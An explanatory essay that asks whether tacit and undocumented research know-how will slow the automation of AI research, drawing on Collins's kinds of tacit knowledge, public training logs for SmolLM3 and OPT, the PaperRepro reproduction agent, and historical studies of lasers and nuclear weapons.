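# Undocumented research know-how as a bottleneck for automated AI research

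## What is undocumented know-how, and why might it hold up automated AI research?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, with little or no human help. At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, that work divides roughly into two jobs. Research engineers write code, run experiments, fix crashes and build datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported on a July 2025 workshop about how far AI could take over both jobs. They found that labs already used their own best models for research, above all for coding, and often before releasing them. Many such models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. Dario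 Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, wrote that AI improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who argued in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set one off. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that even if hardware stays fixed, software progress alone could plausibly make advances come faster and faster. Experts disagree. Some participants at the 2025 workshop expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, while others expected slower progress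 that levels off.

One reason to expect the slower course is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast.

Undocumented know-how is practical knowledge for building frontier AI that is absent from public text because it is secret, nobody wrote it down, or it is hard to put into words. It may be the part of AI research that stays slow as other parts are automated, since AI models get much of what they know from public text. If the missing knowledge matters enough, a system that has read every published paper could still be a poor AI researcher.

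### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without stating it, and sometimes cannot state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's statement leaves open whether we cannot tell at this moment, cannot tell all of it at once, or can never tell.

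The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists, answered by splitting tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but do not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to know. For example, an engineer might always lower a certain setting before a long training run and never mention it, because everyone on the team does the same. The engineer could explain this in a sentence if a newcomer asked the right question.

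Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily or practised skill. Polanyi gave a formula for the curve a cyclist must steer to correct a given tilt. No human can ride a bicycle by applying it, though a robot with faster reactions might. AI research involves little bodily skill. The closest example is an experienced researcher who looks at a graph of training error and senses that the run is going wrong before they can name the fault.

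Collective tacit knowledge lives in a community's shared practice. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal, the style was off, and its kind of attack on relativity was out of date. Collins and Thorne say physicists acquire such judgement mostly by talking in small closed groups. An AI lab's shared sense of which benchmark gains are real, and which ideas deserve a large run, would be knowledge of this sort.

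Much of that last example is called research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and reading their results. We can measure the value of taste in experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses for trials rather than for final training runs or serving users. If one researcher reaches a result with a tenth of the experiment compute that another needs, the first has a compute multiplier of ten over the second.

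Collins holds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, because learning any of them takes time with someone who knows. They differ in how far people can make them explicit. People can easily make relational knowledge explicit, a bit at a time. They can make somatic knowledge explicit in principle, for instance by building a machine that does the task. They cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though Collins says he is not making a prophecy.

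*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. We can't learn how a person knows how to ride a bicycle by asking whether a robot could ride one. This seems a fair philosophical objection, but it matters little for automation, where the question is whether a machine can do the task.

### Why the knowledge is missing, and what would supply it

Collins puts secrets and oversights in one category, but for a lab that wants to automate its research they are quite different problems.

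Secrecy can hold back the rest of the world without holding back the labs most likely to automate AI research. A lab may keep its recipe for post-training (the training after a model's first pass over a large body of text, which shapes its skills and behaviour) in a document that every employee can open. The lab only has to give its own models permission to read the file. Outsiders lack access, but they would get it if the recipe were published or leaked, or if they hired the right person.

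Even a lab's own models have no access to knowledge that nobody wrote down. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare science to an iceberg. Papers and books are the tip. Just below the waterline are lab notebooks, logs and technical notes, which are hard to find and only partly accessible, and below those is what survives only in people's memories. Knowledge of failures ends up at the bottom because papers almost never report dead ends. The remedy is to record more. Georgescu and Narayanamurti see "no intrinsic barrier" to recording things like the reasons behind a design choice, and they suggest AI-assisted notebooks and agents that gather common failures from across a lab's notes. However, starting to record now does not recover what departed colleagues knew.

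When nobody can put the knowledge into words, better note-taking will not help much, and a system has to learn from examples of skilled behaviour or from practice. There is some evidence that examples work. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including code contributions, mathematical answers and papers under peer review. They trained one set of models directly on the texts and judgements, and limited another set to criteria that someone could write as a program or a rubric. The directly trained models predicted the judgements better in every field. Some of the widest gaps were in peer review and creative writing, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging. The researchers note that this fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but do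 not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to put expert tutors' skill into words. The model read conversations in which novice and expert tutors responded to children's arithmetic mistakes, and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then tested several kinds of guidance on 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Those who trained with the model's steps came closer to expert scores than those who trained with steps that experts had stated in interviews. A model may therefore be able to explain know-how that experts cannot explain themselves.

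Both results depend on having many recorded examples of experts at work. Tutors respond to mistakes all day, and reviewers judge thousands of papers. Researchers decide what to put into a frontier training run far less often, and finding out how those decisions turn out is expensive.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case that undocumented know-how will hold up automation runs as follows.

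1. Progress at the frontier needs undocumented know-how. Attempts to rebuild frontier results from published papers alone would test this. If capable outsiders fail, or succeed only after hiring insiders, the premise gains. If rivals catch up quickly without such help, it loses.
2. AI models learn mainly from public text. The make-up of their training bears on this, and it is changing. One lab employee at the 2025 workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. The more of a model's skill comes from practice, the weaker this premise gets.
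3. So the models lack the know-how. This does not follow automatically, since a model might piece a trick together from scattered hints, as a good outsider sometimes does. A direct test would ask models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, or to choose the next experiment, and compare them with experienced staff. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or for setting research strategy.
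4. The other ways of getting it are slow. A model might learn from a lab's records, from its own experiments, or from working beside human researchers. The evidence that counts here is time and cost: how much a model improves after training on internal records, how much experiment compute it burns to rediscover a known trick, and whether it has continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job without a full retraining. (Toner and colleagues wrote that it did not.)
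5. So automation stalls or slows at that point. This depends on how much of the research needs the missing know-how, and on whether a lab's progress levels off as AI takes over the rest.

People who make this argument mostly claim that undocumented know-how will slow automated AI research rather than stall it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. The article lists skills that take real-world experience to learn, from designing experiments to running compute clusters the size of small cities, and says that too much is "locked in individuals' implicit knowledge" or depends on studies that nobody has run. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the sceptics' position that research taste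 and problem selection are the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff and are "precisely the ones current systems demonstrably lack". It also notes that none of the sceptical results limits what AI could achieve with humans still choosing the direction.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti make the same argument about science in general, but their claim that automated research had produced no major breakthroughs is out of date. In July 2026 mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem, that had been found with the AI model Fable (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). Georgescu and Narayanamurti had already set mathematics apart as one of the best-documented sciences. How far that exception protects their argument depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics, where a checker can confirm an answer, or more like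 a laboratory craft. It has features of both, since experiments return a score but large experiments can be very expensive.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the main skeptical paper, grants that missing data will slow the early stages but holds that it "won't stop it from accelerating over time". When researchers replace today's model designs with something new, no body of text about the new design will exist, so AI systems will have to generate their own examples of how to use it. This will take time, and roughly as much again at the next replacement, because "every new paradigm arrives without a corpus". A similar delay at every step makes each step longer but doesn't determine whether each is faster than the one before.

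So both sides expect a delay, but they disagree about how long it would be and whether each new design requires about the same amount of hard-won experience. Forethought's reasoning would fail if each design required more than the last. Watching current progress may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that participants on each side could explain away contrary evidence, since the same shortcoming could be seen as a lasting bottleneck or as a gap that the next improvement would close.

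### An older bottleneck

AI researchers faced a version of this problem with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and facts that people had to enter by hand. Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge this way, is a well-known example. To build such a system for a specialist field, developers interviewed experts or had them think aloud while they worked, then turned what they learned into if-then rules or decision trees. Researchers called the difficulty of doing this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. As Cho and colleagues describe, these methods rely on experts to put into words what they often cannot, and even when experts can, collecting and organising their answers takes a lot of labour.

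Machine learning removed this obstacle wherever data existed. For example, a network can learn to recognise faces from millions of labelled photographs without anyone stating the rules. Tacit knowledge may still be a problem for AI where such data is missing, so the present worry does not necessarily repeat an old mistake.

The present argument concerns missing examples rather than missing rules. Builders of expert systems could watch an expert work and still fail to extract the rules. Developers today can do without the rules but need examples, and for much of frontier AI research no public examples exist. Forethought calls this a gap in data coverage and illustrates it with a financial model in Excel, where the existing data may show the finished spreadsheet but not the steps taken to build it. A machine-learning paper similarly reports the configuration that worked and omits the weeks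 of choices that led to it.

Success at learning from data in other fields does not refute the argument, because it concerns knowledge that is missing from public data. But the obstacle is less fundamental than the one expert systems faced. It can be overcome by producing the data, without anyone having to put the skill into words, and a frontier lab produces some of that data every working day.

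### Can a neural network hold tacit knowledge at all?

Some philosophers and sociologists would object that machines cannot have tacit knowledge at all. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI built on symbols and rules would fail, because skilled performance rests on embodied know-how that rules cannot capture. His argument was directed at rule-based systems, and neural networks are not given rules. Collins made a similar case against expert systems in 1990 and extended it to neural networks in 2018, arguing that however good they become at recognising patterns, they do not acquire the social understanding on which intelligence depends.

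*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes Dreyfus's reasoning in a different direction. It argues that tacit knowledge is impossible in principle to write down, because it consists of many variables that continuously affect one another, and no list of separate rules can reproduce that. If this is right, handbooks can't capture tacit knowledge, but neural networks might still be able to, because they also work by adjusting many interacting quantities at once.

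The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter test in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network merely gives the right answers, it conforms to a rule. To know the rule tacitly, it has to meet three conditions:

- Semantic description: its inputs and outputs must stand for something.
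- Causal systematicity: a single internal mechanism must handle all the sentences that turn on the same fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must share some internal property that steers them to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the condition on syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, which changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Because the two patterns have no property in common, there is no guarantee that the same mechanism processes both.

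Budding replies that the condition is too strict. In a modern language model, inputs with similar meanings have similar internal representations, and that is enough for the model to process them in similar ways. She cites Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 altered one stored association in a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then mostly gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single mechanism handled all the phrasings. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rephrased questions or changed unrelated facts, and a later team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had found where the fact is stored. Recalling a landmark's location is also very different from judging a research programme.

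Collins and Thorne argue that language models seem to grow cleverer because human communities write down their discussions and gradually reach consensus. They argue that models have nothing to draw on at the research front, where little has been written yet.

The practical argument holds whether or not neural networks can have tacit knowledge. If Budding is right that they can, they still have to acquire it from something, and a model cannot learn from a lab's failed runs without access to them. If "knowledge" is the wrong word for anything a network has, a lab that wants to automate its research will still care only whether the system picks experiments that work. For example, Chuma and colleagues describe proof-finding systems such as AlphaProof, which guide their search with learned valuations that no one can state. A proof checker accepts the results whether or not those valuations count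 as knowledge.

The philosophical dispute could matter if some research judgements require membership of a human community, because a model might then fail at them whatever data it received. Collins and Thorne do not go that far. They argue that models mostly do not take part in experts' spoken discussion, are "not invited into the forums" where it happens, and have not served the long apprenticeship needed to make sense of it. They grant that it is close to being technically possible to place a model inside an expert group to learn from its talk, and frontier labs can decide whether to admit models to their own meetings. But Collins and Thorne think that feeding speech into models without the boundaries that expert groups maintain would be dangerous.

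## What do AI researchers know that their papers leave out?

A model with access to a lab's meetings would probably encounter a lot of discussion of broken hardware, messy data and failed experiments. Outsiders seldom learn about these problems because few teams publish a record of a training run as it happened. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public logbooks, covered only runs from 2021 to 2023 and included a request for any others readers knew of.

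Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is one of the fullest later accounts. It describes how the company, which builds and hosts open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The main run used 384 Nvidia H100 chips for nearly a month. Trials and debugging took another 161,280 chip-hours, 58% as many as the main run used. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, writes in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

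SmolLM3 is small by frontier standards. Meta's OPT-175B is older but has 175 billion parameters. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) summarised what went wrong during its training in *OPT* and also released their logbook. Together, the two models' records cover most of what happens in a training run.

### Preparing the data

Papers often name the datasets and sometimes give the proportions, but they rarely give the proportions that the team tried first. Hugging Face started its trials with 25% code because a published study had recommended that share to improve general reasoning, but scores on English tests fell significantly. At 10% code, the team saw no gain on those tests over using no code, and kept that share only because it wanted a model that could program.

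Common sense can also mislead teams choosing training data. Scientific papers can hurt small models, apparently because the style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training text. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss (the model's error in predicting the next token) than training on ordinary web pages, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable, so a team that ranks datasets by loss will sometimes pick the wrong one. In earlier projects, Hugging Face tried two published methods for automatically choosing how much of each dataset to use. The methods mostly increased the share of the largest datasets, and the team went back to choosing by hand.

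The order of the data also matters. The data a model is trained on last strongly influences its behavior, so the team saved its best code and mathematics for the later stages. It limited mathematics to 3% of the first stage because it had only 54 billion suitable mathematics tokens, and a larger share would have meant repeating them more than five times.

Some text makes bad training data for reasons unrelated to its content. Zhang and colleagues dropped several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because those parts had made training less stable in a trial with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

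### Choosing the settings

The two settings that get most of the attention are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update.

Hugging Face tried four learning rates on a model with 1 billion parameters. At 0.05 the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. At 0.0001 the model learned slowly. The other two rates, 0.0005 and 0.005, did about equally well. A rate of 0.0003 later did slightly better than 0.0002 in a trial, but the team chose 0.0002 for the full SmolLM3 run because the higher rate was more likely to cause trouble during long training. A paper would normally report the chosen rate and leave out the reason.

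If a team changes the batch size, it has to change the learning rate too. Each update is the learning rate η multiplied by an average over B samples, so the random variation in the update is proportional to η²/B. If B grows by a factor of k, η has to grow by √k to keep that variation the same, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can fail with AdamW, a popular method of computing updates. To check the new settings, a team can briefly continue the run as two copies, one with the old settings and one with the new, and switch only if the two loss curves match.

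A reader can find a workable learning rate and batch size from public papers. Hugging Face cites work by the Chinese lab DeepSeek which found that performance stays about the same across a wide range of both. It is harder to learn from papers when to abandon the plan. Zhang and colleagues planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 updates and then lower it steadily, but they ended up making a series of changes by hand in response to how the run was going.

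### Jumps in the loss, and broken machines

The changes were a response to loss divergences, when the loss suddenly climbs instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues found that they could usually save the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and continuing with a lower learning rate. The skill was in choosing the checkpoint. They noticed that at about the same time as the loss diverged, the loss scalar (a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero) collapsed and the size of the signals in the model's last layer spiked. So they looked for a checkpoint where the scalar was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

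Some of the other things they tried didn't work, or only partly worked. Switching to a simpler update method made progress stall, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scalar rescued only some runs. It did help to lower the limit on the size of each gradient (the signal for which way to move the parameters) from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training.

According to sam.onl (2026), a talk on large training runs, the open models BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B also had frequent jumps in the loss, and in GLM-130B they became more frequent as training went on. Hugging Face says the causes are still not fully understood, so some of what is missing from papers is missing because nobody knows it.

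Hardware failures take up a surprising amount of time. Over two months on 992 chips, they forced the OPT team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. When Meta later trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. But sam.onl reports that software handled 99% of the recoveries, work that had needed a person's attention in 2022.

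SmolLM3's training run had a similar problem, slowing sharply within hours of launch. The team found that the shared storage system was running out of room and moving parts of the dataset elsewhere while they were still needed for training. The team copied all 24 terabytes onto every machine. Filling a replacement machine would take an hour and a half, so they kept a spare loaded with the data. The slowdowns continued because the software that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, a problem that no trial had been long enough to show.

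### One bug from start to finish

The most expensive fault in the SmolLM3 run involved tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips when the model is too large for one. The way it was handled shows what a practitioner does when a run goes wrong.

1. After about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3 with saved checkpoints of SmolLM2, its older model with 1.7 billion parameters. The new model was doing worse than the old one had at the same point, despite being larger and having better data. The loss curve looked normal.
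2. The team had already tested each change to the design and the data in separate trials, so it suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 had been small enough to do without.
3. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's setup, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss and lower test scores.
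4. It compared the parameters of the two versions and found the cause. Every chip was using the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting values. The pieces of each layer therefore started out correlated, when they should have been independent.
5. It added each chip's number to the seed, so that every chip got a different one, and repeated the comparison. The two versions now matched.
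6. It ran further checks at 3 billion parameters and then restarted the whole run from the beginning.

The team found the fix, a few lines of code, within a day of noticing the problem. The restart and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, equal to a sixth of the main run. The corrected code shows that each chip gets its own seed, but not that the symptom was a disappointing test score alongside a normal loss curve, or that the team could recognise the score as disappointing only because it had kept the old checkpoints.

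The earlier trials had used tensor parallelism too, and their results had seemed reasonable. That is why nobody had thought to test it.

### Which trials to trust, and what has already failed

Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so teams have to judge which small results will carry over to larger models. @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of small experiments among the topics of a talk on OPT-175B. Hugging Face's team drops a change if it makes a small model worse. If a change helps, the team trains for longer, on a model closer to the final one, before trusting the result. It tests data mixtures at the full model size where it can, because a very small model may struggle with many languages that a larger one would learn easily.

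The playbook also describes several dead ends. Two newer methods of updating the parameters, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than AdamW in trials with a 1-billion-parameter model. At 3 billion parameters they diverged more often, and the team went back to AdamW. The team later suspected that the tensor parallelism bug had caused the divergence but never confirmed it. Someone who heard only that "Muon didn't work for them" might therefore draw a false conclusion about Muon. In other trials, extra books, articles and synthetic documents did not improve the model's handling of long texts.

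Failures like these are useful to competitors, since each one is an experiment they don't have to run. But the usefulness of a list of failures depends on how well it explains them, and here even the people who ran the experiments weren't sure of the reason.

### Post-training

After the main run, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 to act as an assistant that could either answer directly or reason step by step. The team ran its small trials at this stage on the final model itself, because behaviour depends too much on the particular model. It saved money by using smaller datasets and simpler methods instead.

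One of Hugging Face's most useful tests was to talk to the model. This uncovered a bug in the data processing that had deleted every system message, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts. Hugging Face says such testing catches quirks that benchmark scores miss. It is also the hardest part of the process to put in a paper, because the tester has to notice that something is wrong before anyone has decided what to measure.

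The team had no suitable test of reasoning over several turns of conversation, so it adapted an existing benchmark. The team was also in a hurry. Training began before many of the tests were ready, and the main test of long documents arrived only a few days before release.

### Recovering what papers omit

Outsiders can work out some of this without any help from the authors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, measured how much. They built PaperRepro, an agent that reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. They sorted the missing details into Collins's three kinds according to what the agent needs before it can get them right:

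- Relational: the agent needs the code of papers that the target paper cites. For example, authors may reuse a component from earlier work and assume that readers know it.
- Somatic: the agent has to run its code and look at the errors, logs and scores. Training schedules are one example.
- Collective: the agent has to compare many implementations from across the field, for example to learn the usual way of preparing a kind of data.

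These definitions stretch Collins's terms. He would probably call most of these details relational, because the authors could have stated them, and PaperRepro even stores its collective knowledge as text. Li and colleagues also count a detail as tacit only if the agent can recover it once it has all of these resources. The three categories therefore exclude anything the agent could never recover, and we cannot use them to estimate how much that is.

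The system has a separate method for each kind. For relational details, five AI reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code, and the system keeps those they consistently find relevant. It then breaks the target paper into components and marks each one as something to copy, adapt or write from scratch. If two cited papers offer the same component, it prefers the more relevant paper, with a small bonus for code that needs no changes. In recommender systems and time series, more than 70% of the first draft was copied or adapted code.

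For somatic details, the agent runs the draft code, checks what went wrong, edits it and tries again. It stops when its results are close enough to the original results or when it reaches a limit on attempts.

To learn collective details, the system first practises on 191 other papers, grouped by how similar their implementations are. After each round, a language model looks for patterns that recur in more than half of a group and keeps those that also improve results on 30 further papers. In one case, the first round produced basic engineering rules, the second training tricks, and the third advice about method, such as using a simpler design. When given a new paper, the agent consults the notes from the three most relevant groups.

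Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers from 2025 onwards about recommender systems, time series and graph learning. They compared the score of the agent's code with the score of the authors' own code and divided the difference by the larger of the two. Code that did not run counted as a gap of 100%. All the systems they compared used Claude Opus 4.5. The average gap was about 80% for a simple general-purpose agent, 34.7% for the best earlier system for reproducing papers, and 10.0% for PaperRepro. PaperRepro's gap ranged from 3.3% in long-term forecasting to 25.4% in anomaly detection.

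They also removed one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Part removed | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Reuse of code from cited papers (relational) | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Notes from many papers (collective) | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Running and debugging (somatic) | 49.6% | 52.3% |

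Running the code mattered most, which fits the SmolLM3 story. Notes made with one model also improved the results of other models, including larger ones.

This is good evidence that a capable model can infer many of the details that authors leave out, but weaker evidence that it could do so in frontier research. While debugging, the agent could see the scores that the original paper reported. The OPT team had no such target when it was deciding which checkpoint to restart from. The experiments were also small enough for the agent to run repeatedly. All the papers described methods that had worked well enough to publish, so reproducing them did not reveal the ideas that their authors had tried and dropped.

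### Which research tasks lean on unwritten knowledge

Training runs are only part of AI research. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a list of more than sixty tasks that people do at frontier labs. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks involved in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the six task categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

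The records above suggest a rough ordering of the tasks by how much unwritten knowledge they need, though Epoch AI did not rate them this way. Build probably needs the least, since there is so much public code to learn from. PaperRepro's first drafts were mostly made of it.

Run needs much more undocumented know-how. It includes watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping finished models available to users. Nearly all the problems that Zhang and colleagues describe belong here. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and found that many details of organising training across large numbers of chips are absent from AI models' training data. Publications and benchmarks cover this work less than other tasks, though it is vital at large compute budgets. It was unclear from the interviews whether this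 would be a major obstacle. The interviewees expected that monitoring training runs would be among the easier tasks to automate because it is often repetitive, and Llama 3's automatic recoveries support this expectation. A poorly documented task can still be easy to automate if the machine reports its own faults quickly.

Decide and Analyze look more difficult. Owen's interviewees thought choosing research directions and interpreting results would be harder to automate than writing code, because both take deep reasoning about new situations. Epoch AI split the tasks that depend on research taste into especially small parts, since people disagree about them. Its example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. A log might record the decision, but unless someone explains it, a reader won't know which alternatives the team considered or why it rejected them.

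### How much is already public

One objection is that the know-how described here can't be very secret, since all of it comes from public documents. The playbook is not the only one. The Decoder reported in *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* that Hugging Face has also released a free manual of nearly 100 pages on efficient training, based on more than 4,000 experiments. Any new model can learn from these texts.

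Researchers can also use the know-how built into open models without understanding it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models from the design of Llama. Hugging Face points out that starting from a proven design gives a team the benefit of years of other people's debugging. An AI system could start from a proven design too.

For small and medium-sized models, the objection seems mostly right. Much of the practical knowledge that newcomers once had to learn from colleagues is now written down, and PaperRepro suggests models can fill in many of the remaining details.

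Published know-how is less complete for frontier models. The experiments in the free manual used at most 512 chips, while Llama 3 used about 16,000, so they would have missed problems that appear only in very large runs. Hugging Face could compare the designs of leading models only where their developers had disclosed them, as DeepSeek and Moonshot had. What developers don't disclose stays inside their companies unless it leaks or departing employees take it with them.

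Written lessons are also of limited help to the people who wrote them. The Hugging Face team had already trained StarCoder, StarCoder2, SmolLM and SmolLM2, but was still surprised repeatedly while training SmolLM3. Experience helped when the loss curve became noisy, because the team remembered a shuffling bug from years earlier and found a similar fault in the new code. But it had no similar memory to help with the seed bug, which it found by ruling out everything else.

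A model can learn from the playbook to compare runs with and without tensor parallelism. It will still have to use computing power to run the comparison, and on a new cluster with new software the fault will probably be somewhere else.

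## How quickly does such know-how spread between laboratories?

When one laboratory achieves something new, others have to work out how to do it without its staff or records. The time they take is indirect evidence of how hard the missing know-how is to acquire. If capable rivals need decades, AI systems that start from public text may also face a long delay. If rivals need only months, they must be getting the know-how from somewhere, and it matters whether an AI system could get it the same way.

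### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run one above about half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make it.

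Collins found seven British laboratories by asking each group for the names of others. He found no more in three further searches, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because everyone could tell whether it worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a working beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

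Nobody Collins spoke to had built a laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Apart from the originator, every laboratory in the study that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

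Secrecy explains some of this. The laboratories were competing, and many answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

The builders also left things out because they did not know what mattered. The laser would not fire if the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode was too long, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not give the wire's length, so people who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ended up with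 too long a wire.

Experts sometimes passed on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow this advice found the machining impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

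The study shows that contact helped, but it is weaker evidence that contact was necessary. Collins said the laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument, because the field was so new that few physicists had learned the relevant skills in training. He also acknowledged that a group might reinvent the device without help, and noted that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories with nobody to ask. Most groups could phone someone for help, so they had little reason to keep working alone until they succeeded.

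Other skills have spread far more slowly. Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and Western groups could not repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied how nuclear weapons had spread and interviewed American weapons designers. They concluded that design depends on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons. Anyone who wanted to make them again would have to reinvent much of the skill. An AI lab might have the same problem if it let its researchers go before its models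 had learned what the researchers knew.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American plutonium bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had scientists who had worked on the American project.

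Designers interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons laboratories, had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but they were emphatic that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full design experience.

One objection is that the Soviet Union needed more than a design to make a bomb. It also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and nobody can say how much of the four years was spent on that and how much was due to missing know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, and also accept that a group willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude weapon fairly quickly.

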